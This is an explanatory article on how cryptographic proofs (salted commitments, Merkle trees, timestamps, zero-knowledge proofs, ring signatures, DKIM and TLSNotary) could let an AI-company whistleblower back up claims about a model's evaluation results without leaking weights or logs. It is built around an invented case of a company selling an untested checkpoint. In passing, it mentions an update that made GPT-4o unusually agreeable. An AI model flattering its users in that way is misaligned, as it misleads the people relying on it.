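# Cryptographic proofs about AI models as a substitute for handing over weights, data or documents

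## What an employee would have to prove, and the ideas involved

A cryptographic proof about an AI model lets an outsider check a statement about the model's files without seeing them. The statement might be that a document existed last March, or that a model gave a particular answer to a particular question. The general theory dates from the 1980s, and researchers have been adapting it to machine learning since about 2017. One possible use is whistleblowing. An employee of an AI company may find something alarming in the company's artifacts, meaning the files that make up or document a model. These include the weights (the numbers learned in training which, with the model's code, determine its behaviour), training data, test logs and internal reports. Handing them over is often illegal, unsafe or both. A proof might partly replace that disclosure, but how far depends on what the employee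 wants to show and who is able to make the proof.

### An invented case

Suppose Ruth works on the testing team of Tarn, a company that sells a language model. In March Tarn published a safety report on checkpoint A, one saved version of the model's weights. The report included an evaluation, which consists of a set of test inputs, a way of running the model on them and a rule for scoring the outputs. The inputs were 200 tasks in breaking into computer systems, and A solved 22. Tarn's policy forbids selling any model that solves more than 40. Tarn then kept training the model, and Ruth believes it now sells a later checkpoint, B. She has seen an internal log in which B solves 61 tasks, and an email in which a colleague sent that log to two managers. She can open the log and the email from her work account, but she cannot copy either checkpoint.

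Companies do test one checkpoint and sell another, sometimes openly. OpenAI (2024) listed two checkpoints in the system card for its o1 model, the safety report that accompanied the release. It ran its standard safety evaluations on the released checkpoint, but outside testers' attacks and its own tests of catastrophic capabilities used a near-final one. OpenAI reasoned that the later changes were small improvements in following instructions and formats, so the earlier results still applied. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, found this unacceptable because the capability tests were meant to show whether the product was dangerous, and someone at OpenAI had said in public that the released version should be better than the checkpoint behind some of the scores. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, the company did the same on a smaller scale with that model.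 Results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 come from the final snapshots "unless otherwise specified".

None of this is misconduct in itself. A checkpoint that differs from the tested one may be just as safe, so Ruth has to prove both that B is not A and that B fails the test.

Ruth could give the log or B's weights directly to a journalist or a regulator, but she could then be dismissed, sued and possibly prosecuted. Export law can add to the legal risk. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts how a US directive cut off every foreign national from two Anthropic models, including the company's own foreign staff. Under an order like that, sending a file to a foreign colleague could be an offence. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, stronger legal protection for people in Ruth's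 position is one of the ideas on which opponents in the regulation debate largely agree. Disclosure would also harm Tarn, because the weights are its product and the log would give competitors its test questions. The public may have the most to lose. The model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A company can filter and monitor such a model while it runs on the company's machines. Once the weights are out, anyone who has them can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Even the log of a hacking test may contain working attacks.

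So the public mostly gets testimony. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and they thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Readers can consider the number of sources and the reporter's record, but they have no file to check.

### Seven kinds of claim

Ruth's story contains several claims, and mathematics can establish some of them much more fully than others. A statement about files is mathematical if a computer could determine whether it is true from the files alone.

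| Claim | In Ruth's case | Is it a mathematical statement about files? |
|---|---|---|
| A record existed on a date | The log existed by 3 April | The match between a file and its fingerprint is; the date is not |
| A record came from the company | The email came from Tarn's mail server | Yes for the digital signature; no for whose signature it is |
| A model gave a certain output | B wrote a working attack for task 17 | Yes |
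| A model has a certain score | B solves 61 of 200 tasks | Yes, if a program does the scoring |
| The deployed model is the tested one | It is not: customers get B, and the report describes A | Only the comparison of the two files |
| A model was trained in a certain way | Tarn trained B further on hacking exercises | Yes for the steps from given data to given weights; no for whether the records are complete |
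| Managers knew | Two managers read the log before the launch | No |

Outputs and scores are the clearest cases. B is a long list of numbers, and inference (running a trained model on an input to get an output) is arithmetic on that list. Those numbers, the prompt, the code and any random choices together determine the output. A score comes from applying a marking scheme to many outputs. Whether 61 out of 200 means that B is dangerous is a judgement about the test, which no computation on B's weights can settle.

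The claim that the deployed model is the tested one is among the hardest to establish, even though comparing two files is the easiest mathematics in the table. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) explain why in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. A safety claim about a hosted model combines two assertions: that some configuration had the property, and that the system people reach under that name is that configuration. The first can be true and the second false without anyone lying. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had evaluated it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held.

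Outsiders have few ways to check which model a company is serving. OpenAI attaches an identifying field to its models' answers, and Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of it across six model names over two months. They found that none of the names, including dated snapshots, pointed to one stable configuration. A configuration includes the serving software and hardware as well as the weights, so a changed field does not necessarily mean a changed checkpoint. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned names and seven published safety figures, but none published anything that would let an outsider verify that the model being served was the one in its safety documents. This finding is about disclosure and does not show whether any of the nine had switched models.

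One can also query the model from outside and compare its answers with those expected of the claimed model. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing methods of this kind either accuse honest companies that have only changed their settings within permitted limits, or miss derivatives of the claimed model. Ruth's B is a derivative of A, so a method that misses derivatives could well pass it.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Inside AI 16* gives a real example of a claim about training. A self-described Huawei employee alleged on GitHub that a team there had repeatedly taken the weights of competitors' models, first Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and then DeepSeek-V3, to make its own progress look fast. Huawei acknowledged only that it had consulted open-source code, as others do. In principle, a company accused of this could prove that its weights came from a random initialization through recorded training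 steps. The employee could not produce a comparable proof without the weights and the training records.

None of these methods can prove that managers knew. The closest provable statement is that an email with a certain text left a certain server for two named addresses. Witnesses would have to say whether the two managers opened the attachment and understood it.

Researchers have built tools for much of the middle of the table. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing systems into proofs of inference, proofs that each training step followed from the stated data and weights, and audits of some property of the training. One kind of audit certifies how well a given checkpoint does on inputs the auditor picked, and the work this takes does not grow with the length of training. A survey quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) divides work from 2017 to 2024 in nearly the same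 way, into training, inference and testing.

### Hashes, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, commonly 64 characters long however large the file is. Change one comma in Ruth's log and its hash changes completely, and in practice nobody can find two files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check that they hold the same file by reading 64 characters over the telephone. *Safety cases we can check together* proposes using hashes to address the problem of A and B by including an identifying hash in the name of each deployed snapshot. If Tarn put such a hash in its safety report and another on its product, anybody could see whether the two matched. They would still have to take Tarn's word that its servers run the file behind the hash, unless they could replay the model's answers.

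A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. Opening the commitment means revealing all or part of the secret so that others can check it against the published value. A hash can serve as a commitment if there is a precaution against guessing the secret. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a scheme that uses commitments to monitor a company's computing. Taps on the network capture evidence of what the machines ran, the company stores that evidence, and an outside inspector receives only signed hashes of it. The inspector cannot read the evidence from the hashes, but could detect a doctored version because its hash would not match.

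Opening a commitment reveals at least part of the secret. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this.

Suppose Ruth has two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds both behind his back, shows her one, hides it again, and then shows her either the same ball or the other, choosing at random. He asks whether he switched. Ruth can see the colours, so she is always right. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess and would be right only half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

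Ruth is the prover, the party that makes the proof, and her friend is the verifier, the party that checks it. The secret input is what she can see and he cannot. Soundness means that a false statement almost never passes the check, which here is one time in a million, or less with more rounds. The proof is zero-knowledge because it convinces him of the statement and reveals nothing else about the secret input. The friend always knows whether he switched, so he could have written out the whole list of questions and correct answers by himself, and therefore cannot have learned anything about the colours from it.

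By the same argument, a film of the game would prove nothing to a newspaper's readers, who might suspect that the two players had agreed on the answers beforehand. This is a problem for a whistleblower. Cryptographers deal with it by replacing the friend's choices with random challenges that the prover's computer derives from a hash of the proof so far. The prover cannot control the hash in any useful way, and the result is a single file that anyone can check at any time.

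Proofs about AI models mostly take that form. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving facts about trained language models, the public part of the statement includes the model's architecture, the evaluation texts, a commitment to the weights and a claimed result. The secret input is the weights and the intermediate numbers computed as the model runs. An auditor who checks the proof learns that the committed weights give that result, but learns nothing else about the weights. In Ruth's case, the public part would be the 200 tasks, a commitment to B and the number 61.

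### The prover must hold the secret input

The person making a proof must have the secret input. Someone who has only been told that the balls differ in colour cannot play the game, even if the source is reliable. Ruth is in the same position with B. She knows its score from the log, but the proof has to be computed from the weights, which she does not have. Better engineering cannot change this, because a method that let people without the weights produce valid proofs about them would also let them prove false claims, which would make the proofs worthless.

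One employee seldom controls a company's weights, and the most dangerous models are likely to be the best guarded. OpenAI added encryption and stricter access controls for its Astra checkpoints once it judged that the model might reach the highest level of hacking ability on its scale. Researchers who design these proofs generally assume that the company will run them. *Beyond Training* (2026) defines proofs of inference as ones the platform produces alongside each output. None of the four vendors the paper examined offered these proofs as a product, and it rates the technique as still in need of research because a proof for the largest models takes far too much time and computing.

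There are exceptions, but they are of limited help. If a company publishes its weights, anyone can be the prover, but anyone can also rerun the test, so there is little need for a proof. A few engineers at a company like Tarn may be able to load B on its machines. But an engineer who did so to build a proof in secret would be running a very large unauthorised job on hardware that the company monitors, and would face many of the same legal risks as someone who copied the file.

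Ruth holds the log and the email, so she can be the prover for statements about them, such as that they existed by a certain day or contain a certain line. Only Tarn, or someone it gives access to by choice or because the law requires it, can be the prover for the statement that B solves 61 of the 200 tasks.

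## Hash commitments and timestamps

The simplest thing Ruth can prove about the log is that it existed, in exactly its present form, by a certain date. She can prepare that proof months before deciding whether to show the log to anyone, by making a commitment to it and having someone trustworthy date the commitment.

### Hiding and binding

To commit to a message m, Ruth picks a random number r and publishes

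Commit(m; r) = H(r ‖ m)

Here H is a hash function, such as SHA-256 with its 256-bit output, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. She opens the commitment by revealing m and r. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with the published value.

Cryptographers ask a commitment to be hiding and binding. Hiding means that nobody can learn anything about m from the published value alone. Binding means that Ruth cannot later open the same value to a different message. Binding comes from the hash function, since a different opening would give her two inputs with the same hash. (The length of r has to be fixed in advance, or she could move the boundary between r and m and present a different message.)

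Hiding takes more care. Suppose Tarn scores its models from 0.0 to 100.0, to one decimal place, and somebody publishes a hash of B's score without r. There are only 1,001 possible scores, so a laptop can hash them all in well under a second and see which one matches. This reveals B's score without running the hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do.

The random number r, called a salt, makes such guessing impractical. A 256-bit salt has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and a guesser would have to try them with each possible score. The committer has to choose a fresh salt for every commitment and keep it secret until she opens the commitment. If she loses the salt, she cannot open the commitment.

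Even a long log that no stranger could guess word for word needs a salt, because Tarn already has the log. If Ruth posted its bare hash, Tarn's security team could hash every file on the company's servers, find the match and look up who had opened that file. With a salt, the search fails because no hash that Tarn can compute matches the published value.

### Opening one record among many

A Merkle tree lets someone commit to many records with a single hash and open them one at a time.

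A committer with 1,024 evaluation logs hashes each log with its own salt. She then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512. She repeats this pairing until, after ten rounds, one hash remains, called the root, which she publishes.

To open a single log, she reveals the log, its salt and ten sibling hashes, which are the hashes that her log's branch was paired with in each round. The verifier hashes the log with its salt, joins the result to the first sibling, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining sibling. If the final hash matches the published root, the log was in the tree. At 32 bytes per hash, the ten siblings take up 320 bytes however long the logs are, and a tree of a million logs would need only 20 siblings.

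Those ten hashes hide the other 1,023 logs. The first sibling is the hash of one neighbouring log, the next covers two logs, and the last covers 512. The neighbouring log is the most vulnerable, because if it contained only a score and had no salt, the verifier could find the score by guessing, as with the bare hash.

Ruth could build a smaller tree from the lines of her log, with one leaf for each of the 200 tasks and blank leaves to bring the number up to 256. She could then open the line for a harmless task with eight sibling hashes and keep the working attacks secret. A reader would learn that the line was in the file she committed to. They would not learn that the file was genuine, or that the remaining lines supported her. (Proofs of inference use commitments of this general kind to fix a model's weights.)

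### Dating a commitment

Someone still has to vouch for the date of a commitment. This is usually a timestamping authority, a service that signs hashes together with the current time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure.

Ruth would send the authority her commitment, and the authority would send back a token containing the commitment, the time, a serial number and its digital signature. The authority never receives the log. The standard forbids it to examine the hash beyond checking its length, or to identify the requester in the token. The authority may still learn who Ruth is, because it can ask for identification separately and can see the network address her request comes from. Adams and colleagues point out that two tokens for the same file contain the same hash, so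 an observer could link them. If Ruth uses a new salt for each request, the hashes differ.

Anyone who steals the authority's signing key can issue backdated tokens. Once the theft is known, nobody can rely on any token signed with that key unless the authority's own records show which tokens are genuine. As one remedy, the standard suggests using two independent authorities. Keys also become easier to break over time, so anyone who expects a dispute in ten years should have the old token timestamped again before its key becomes too weak.

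A public ledger removes the need to trust a single authority. The idea is older than cryptocurrencies. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked out how to chain timestamps around 1990, and the company Surety later printed a hash every week in the *New York Times*, where no one could alter it. Bitcoin is the common choice today. Each block of its ledger contains the hash of the block before, so a forger who changed an old block would have to redo the enormous computation behind every later one. The free service OpenTimestamps gathers many people's hashes into a Merkle tree and writes only the root into a block. Each user keeps the sibling hashes needed to recompute the root from their own hash. The clock on a Bitcoin block can be off by an hour or two, which is accurate enough for a dispute about months.

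Both methods prove that a file existed before some moment. If Ruth timestamps the log on 3 April and Tarn launches B in May, she cannot have invented the log in response to the launch, but she could still have invented it on 2 April.

### A ledger of unpatched software flaws

Anthropic has used commitments for a problem much like Ruth's. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so publishing the evidence would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, instead published 15 hashes of reports and working exploits. They promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. They acknowledged in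 a footnote that a commitment doesn't prove anything about what is in the files, which "could be empty".

Carlini and colleagues say they rely on the difficulty of working back from a hash to a file, but that only protects the secret from outsiders. A dishonest committer could prepare two files in advance unless the hash function also has a stronger property, that nobody can find two files with the same hash. The version of SHA-3 they used has both properties, so their commitments are still secure.

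On 22 May Anthropic replaced this short list with a public ledger. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, noted at the time that "disclosed" there means reported to the software's maintainers, not made public. By then Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects. By 2 November, the date of the latest figures, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The ledger had 7,349 entries because it also includes findings that Anthropic plans to report or has struck out.

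According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each entry is the SHA-3-512 hash of a document in canonical JSON, a text format for structured data. "Canonical" means that the same content is always written the same way, with sorted field names, no spaces between the parts, and a fixed character encoding. Without this rule, a stray space would give the same finding a different hash. The document names the project, describes the flaw, where it is in the code and how to reproduce it, and records when Claude found it and how severe Claude and an outside security firm judged it to be. It includes only a hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw, so Anthropic can reveal the document without revealing the attack code.

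Anthropic lists no salt among the fields. A page of technical description provides much the same protection, since an outsider would have to guess its exact wording. An entry committed early, with most of its fields still empty, has less protection.

Anthropic reveals the entries in stages. At first the public sees only the hash and a commitment date. After a report goes to the maintainers, the ledger also shows its status, severity ratings and discovery date. The project's name and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure window closes. The full document normally follows, so that anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash.

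A hash commitment doesn't force the committer to reveal what was committed, so the timing of disclosure depends on policy. Anthropic's window for disclosing vulnerabilities has been 90 days. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, with extensions in some cases. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic explains that it shortened the window because different models increasingly find the same flaws, which therefore no longer stay secret for three months. It also acknowledges that some serious findings had passed the old deadline without being published.

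Anthropic marks an entry "withdrawn" if, for example, it retracts the finding, learns that the flaw was already known, or edits the document, which produces a new hash and a new entry. It marks an entry "duplicate" if the flaw is the same as another of its own findings. In either case the hash stays on the ledger, but if Anthropic marks the entry before revealing the document, the public never sees more than the hash and the date.

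The 2 November update shows why those labels matter. Three of the dashboard's totals, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers, were lower than a month before. Anthropic explained that many reported findings had duplicated its other findings, and that it had stopped counting these duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. In late August there were 245 withdrawn entries and two that Anthropic then called "merged".

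VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a company that tracks security flaws, took the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic counts a flaw that outsiders already knew about as withdrawn, so it is more likely that Claude kept finding the same flaws. VulnCheck also suspects that a bug inflates the number of entries marked "disclosed". The totals give this some support, because the entries marked disclosed, fixed, withdrawn and duplicate add up to 7,377, which is 28 more than the ledger contains. Either the categories overlap or one of the counts is wrong.

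The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that Anthropic did not update the ledger for more than three months after its launch, then added a large batch of entries at once. For an entry in that batch dated June, outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it existed in June. A token from a timestamping authority would have proved this at almost no cost. Anthropic does publish a hash of each complete snapshot, so anyone who saved or timestamped that hash could detect a later change to the snapshot.

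The ledger proves that certain documents existed by the day they appeared on it, but not that they are true. People check that by reproducing the flaw each document describes. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of Claude's findings by November and confirmed 6,009 of them. Hashing would have worked equally well for the 367 they did not confirm. Anthropic had also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without that review, and it cautions that these may include false alarms.

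A commitment also doesn't show that a finding is new. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written in June, describes several entries for flaws that seem to have been patched before Anthropic reported them. The maintainers or another researcher may have found these flaws first. Anthropic could still have committed to such a finding in good faith.

### Committing to every answer

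Commitments also allow an old trick, which is to predict every possible result and later reveal only the correct prediction. Suppose a man who has never worked at Tarn wants to pass for an insider. In March he publishes 201 salted commitments, one for each sentence from "B solves 0 of the 200 tasks" to "B solves 200 of the 200 tasks". They all look like random characters, so nobody can tell that they contradict one another. When the real figure of 61 leaks in June, he opens the matching commitment and never mentions the others. His timestamp is genuine and his opening is valid, even though he didn't know the figure in March.

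A Merkle tree simplifies the trick because all 201 sentences fit under one root, so he publishes one hash and opens one leaf. A careful verifier might notice that the opening includes eight sibling hashes, which means the tree had room for 256 statements.

The remedy is a ledger that contains every commitment a person or company has made, with one statement per entry and no deletions. Readers can then see that the man opened only one of 201 entries and treat the 200 unopened ones as misses. This works only if readers give no credit to commitments made elsewhere, since he could otherwise spread the 201 sentences over 201 accounts.

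Evidence can be selective without any deceit. After the Mythos announcement, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argued that the public had seen a "highlight reel" and could not tell how often the model raised false alarms. The ledger partly addresses this concern. Its entries have a fixed format, their hashes remain posted, and anybody can count the ones that Anthropic struck out. But it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or intends to report. In November it had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates. In June Garrity noticed that a FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had already publicised was missing from the ledger. The flaw is on the November dashboard, but an outsider could notice the omission only because the flaw was already public.

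A whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous cannot keep such a ledger, because it has to be tied to a known person. She is better protected if she commits to the whole log rather than to a sentence about it. Someone can prepare 201 sentences in advance, but not every possible log of 200 hacking attempts, with its commands, error messages and running times, in the hope that one matches Tarn's copy.

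### Fingerprints of model weights

Checkpoints can be hashed just as logs can, and hashing even a very large one takes minutes rather than days. If two weight files have the same digest (another word for a hash), they are identical, and with the same code and settings they are the same model. An engineer at Tarn who could read both checkpoints could therefore compare A with B and write down their 64-character digests without copying any weights. The digests would become useful once Tarn, or somebody with power over Tarn, produced the files to compare them with.

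Some of these purposes require a hash without a salt. For example, the proposal to put a hash in the name of each deployed snapshot works only if the same weights always give the same value. But anyone who already has a file can then check whether it matches an unsalted hash. This would expose a company that had secretly renamed somebody else's openly published model, unless the company had trained the model a little further, which would change the hash.

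Different digests do not prove that two models have different weights. Saving the same weights in another file format, splitting them across more files or adding a line of descriptive text changes the bytes, and so changes the hash. One can avoid this by hashing the weights themselves in an agreed order and number format, much as Anthropic does with its JSON documents. A Merkle tree over the model's layers could also show which layers had changed.

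Quantization, which means rounding a model's weights to fewer bits, is harder to deal with. Companies often do it to make a model cheaper to run. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounded model usually behaves much like the original, but its weights are different numbers, so its hash has no visible relation to the old one. Tarn could truthfully say that its product has a different hash from checkpoint A because it is a rounded copy of A. To check this, someone with both files would have to repeat the rounding and see whether the result matched. So Ruth could not use a mismatch alone to prove that Tarn had switched models.

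Model signing shows who made a file, which a digest alone does not. The main open standard is the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, which the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published in 2025. The publisher lists every file in the model with its hash, signs the list and distributes the signature alongside the model. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key or through Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to a verified account and records it in a public, append-only log, which also dates the signature. The chipmaker NVIDIA signs models in its public catalogue this way.

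The standard is meant to protect people who download models against tampered copies. Tarn's customers never download B, so they have no file to check, and a signature is no better than a hash at showing what the server is running. Signing could still help in a case like Ruth's, though only Tarn can make the signature. If Tarn had signed the digest of checkpoint A when it published the safety report, it could not later claim that the report was about some other file.

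## Proving where a document came from while hiding most of it

Even with a timestamp, Ruth could have invented the log herself. A stranger needs some evidence that the log, or at least the claim about it, came from inside Tarn. Employees hold reports and messages far more often than weights, so the tools most of them could use are those that authenticate documents. These tools rely on digital signatures. Someone signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. How much a signature helps Ruth depends on who made it and what they signed.

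### Signing as one member of a group

If Ruth signs the sentence "Checkpoint B solved 61 of the 200 tasks" with her own key, she identifies herself. If she sends it anonymously, nobody has a reason to believe she works at Tarn. In *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), Rivest, Shamir and Tauman proposed the ring signature, which shows that one member of a named group signed a message but not which one. Their example was a cabinet minister leaking a story about the prime minister.

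Suppose the group, called the ring, consists of Amir, Ruth and Carla. Each has a public key, which here is a rule for turning a number x into another number y. Anyone can apply Amir's rule, but only Amir, who has the secret key, can work back from y to x.

A ring signature is a calculation that has to end where it began. In this miniature version all numbers run from 0 to 99 and wrap around, so 105 becomes 5. Take a starting number, add Amir's y and scramble the result, then do the same with Ruth's y and with Carla's. The last result must equal the starting number. To scramble a number, multiply it by 7 and add 13, where the 13 comes from a hash of the message. Ruth signs as follows:

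1. She hashes her message, which gives her the 13.
2. She picks a random starting number, say 50.
3. She picks a random x for Amir and another for Carla, and applies their public recipes. Say this gives a y of 55 for Amir and 24 for Carla.
4. She calculates the y that she needs herself. Going forwards, 50 plus 55 is 5, which scrambles to 48. Going backwards, the last scramble has to give 50, so its input must be 91. Taking away Carla's 24 leaves 67, and the scramble that gives 67 has the input 22. Ruth's y must turn 48 into 22, so it is 74.
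5. She uses her secret key to find the x that her own recipe turns into 74.
6. She publishes the message, the three public keys, the starting number and the three x's.

A reader applies the three recipes to the x's, gets 55, 74 and 24, and hashes the message to get 13. The calculation then goes from 50 to 48 to 67 and back to 50, so the signature is valid. If somebody changed a word of the message, the hash would no longer be 13 and the calculation would almost certainly not return to 50.

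Real ring signatures use numbers hundreds of digits long. An encryption function E, whose key k is the hash of the message, does the scrambling. For r members and a starting number v, the condition is

E<sub>k</sub>(y<sub>r</sub> ⊕ E<sub>k</sub>(y<sub>r−1</sub> ⊕ … E<sub>k</sub>(y<sub>1</sub> ⊕ v) …)) = v

where ⊕ is a kind of addition on binary digits. An outsider can choose an x for every member, but to make the calculation return to v he would have to run one of the recipes backwards, and he has none of the secret keys.

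Ruth calculated her own x and chose the other two at random, but all three values look equally random. Amir or Carla could have produced the same signature with the same probability. Rivest and colleagues proved that even someone with unlimited computing power has no better than a one-in-three chance of identifying the signer from the signature alone.

The reader learns that someone with one of those three secret keys signed that exact sentence. The signature doesn't authenticate the log, which Ruth need not attach. Conveniently for Ruth, she doesn't need Amir's or Carla's agreement, and they may never hear of the signature. But they may come under suspicion, and they cannot use the signature to clear themselves.

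Signing takes little computation, only the work of one ordinary signature plus one or two multiplications for each other member. With common 2,048-bit keys, each member adds about half a kilobyte, so a ring of 100 takes up about 50 kilobytes. If Ruth generates the other members' numbers from a secret seed, she can later reveal the seed to prove that she was the signer, but anyone who finds it on her laptop can prove it too.

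The main obstacle is finding the keys. According to the blog post *Today's ring signatures and related tools*, the cryptocurrency Monero is the only real use of ring signatures so far, and whistleblowers lack an established network of public keys tied to real people. The post describes Nostringer, a tool that uses keys from the social network Nostr, but few AI company employees are likely to have an account there. *Git-Ring; Easy SSH Ring Signatures* is more promising because it uses the login keys that the code-hosting sites GitHub and GitLab publish for their users, and many engineers already have such keys. A reader would still have to establish that the accounts belong to Tarn's staff, and Ruth would draw attention if she uploaded her first key a week before the leak. Neither tool has had a security audit.

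Company login accounts can replace the ring. Aztec's *StealthNote* describes an app of the same name for companies that use Google accounts. When an employee logs in, Google signs a token containing their name, their email address and a hash of their message, which the app supplies. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that Google signed a token for this message and someone at this company, without revealing the name or address. The employee could be anyone with an account at the company, and nobody has to collect keys. But Google handles the login, and Tarn's administrators may be able to see which employees have used the app. Tarn could also create an account and post as an employee who doesn't exist.

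Anonymity within a group can be much weaker than the group's size suggests. If Ruth signs in a ring of 300 engineers but Tarn's records show that only six people opened the log, Tarn has only six suspects. *A quick intro to ring signatures* warns that readers may also recognise the signer's writing style, or suspect whoever has been complaining about the subject. A larger ring doesn't help with this, and it makes the signature somewhat less credible if most members could not have known the secret.

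### Proving one sentence of an email

Tarn's mail server may already have signed some of the evidence. Most email carries a signature under the DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) standard, which helps the receiving server reject forged messages. The sending server hashes the body of the email, including any attachments, places that hash in the headers, and signs the headers, which usually include the sender, recipient and subject. ZK Email's *DKIM Verification* shows that the matching public key is in DNS, the public directory for looking up domain names.

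Anyone who has a complete signed email can therefore prove which company's server sent it, but only by revealing all of it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reveals only a chosen passage. The server's public key, a search pattern and the text it matches are public, while the email and its signature stay secret. The proof shows that the signature on the headers is valid, that the body has the hash given in the headers, and that the revealed text is what the pattern finds in that email.

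The pattern has to specify where the text appears in the email as well as what it looks like. Otherwise Ruth could send an email with "From:" and the name of Tarn's head of safety on a line in the body, and pass that line off as the real sender header. With a suitable pattern, she could reveal the sentence about the 61 tasks and show that the sender was at Tarn, while hiding the names and everything else. DKIM signatures can include the time of signing, so she could also prove the date.

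An ordinary laptop can make these proofs. Londhe and colleagues tested two proof systems, UltraHonk and Groth16, on a 2024 MacBook Pro. UltraHonk took 3.8 to 15.1 seconds to make a proof and 1.7 to 5.8 seconds to check it. Groth16 took 6.9 to 33 seconds to make a proof but only 0.19 seconds to check it, and its proof was 805 bytes, compared with about 14 kilobytes for UltraHonk. Groth16 needs a preparatory step for each type of proof, and anyone who secretly kept the random numbers from that step could forge proofs. The software is free and open source.

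Proving time grows with the length of the email, and the test emails were only a few thousand bytes long. A log of 200 hacking attempts attached to an email could be hundreds of times longer. The prover can save work by hashing the beginning of the email outside the proof, but this helps only if the sentence she wants to reveal comes near the end.

Companies replace their DKIM keys from time to time, and the new DNS record overwrites the old one. ZK Email's *The DKIM Public Key Archive* (2024) explains that old emails were very hard to verify because nobody was keeping track of the old keys, so the project built a public archive of those keys. A verifier who takes a key from an archive has to trust that the archive recorded it correctly. Ruth can reduce the problem by saving the DNS record when she saves the email and timestamping both.

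If a secret key leaks, anyone who has it can forge emails from Tarn with any date. Tarn could even publish an expired secret key, then dismiss every email signed with it as a possible forgery. A timestamp from before the key got out would answer that objection, because only Tarn had the key then. But Tarn itself can still forge emails, since it always has its current key. Londhe and colleagues assume that the mail servers are honest, whereas a company hunting for a leaker could plant a false email with a valid signature and see whether it reached the press.

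Ruth's email may not have a signature. Mail providers sign messages on their way out, but her colleague and the two managers all have accounts at Tarn, so the message may never have left the company's system. She can find out by looking for a DKIM signature in the full headers. If there isn't one, cryptography can't supply one later. Even a successful proof hides the rest of the email only from the public, because Tarn can search its own mail for the sentence that Ruth reveals and see who received it.

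### Web pages and the notary

Much of a company's internal discussion takes place in chat, which has no equivalent of DKIM. Ruth can usually open the chat, or the dashboard that displays B's scores, in a browser. Her browser's connection uses TLS, the protocol behind the padlock symbol, but TLS does not let her prove to anyone else what she saw. The browser and the server use the same secret key to authenticate everything they send each other. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that a user with that key can write any transcript she likes, so the record of a session she ran alone is no better evidence than a screenshot.

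TLSNotary, an open-source project, solves this by including the verifier in the session. Ruth's computer and the verifier's together act as the browser, and each holds only a share of the key. They encrypt and decrypt messages using multi-party computation (MPC), in which computers calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. Ruth cannot forge the server's messages because she never has the whole key while the session is running, and the verifier cannot read them. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) describes the later phases, in which Ruth commits to the transcript, reveals the parts she chooses, and proves that they match the commitment.

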